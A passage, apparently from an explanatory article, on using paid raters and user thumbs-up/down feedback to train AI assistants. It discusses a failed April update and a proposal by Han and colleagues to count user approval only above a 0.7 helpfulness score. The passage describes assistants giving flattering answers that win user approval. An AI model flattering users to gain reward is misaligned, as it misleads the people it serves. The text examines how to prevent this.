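Ignoring user reactions would also be a mistake. Paid raters follow guidelines, and they usually didn't ask the question and don't have to act on the answer. A rater might approve code that looks correct, while the programmer who asked for it runs it, sees it crash and gives it a thumbs-down. Without user feedback, a company could release an assistant that follows the company's guidelines perfectly but annoys most of its users. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised within days that the April update was a failure.

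Complaints can be unfair too, since people may complain about a justified refusal or an unwelcome truth. A company can have someone read a sample of the conversations behind the complaints before it changes the model. This is slower than training on every thumbs-down, but it helps separate real faults, such as code that crashes, from answers that only upset the user.

If a company does train on reactions, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. In the business plan example, a minimum primary reward of 0.7 would exclude the flattering answer however much people liked it. This works only if the primary reward gives flattery a low score, so the company would have to test for that before relying on the rule.
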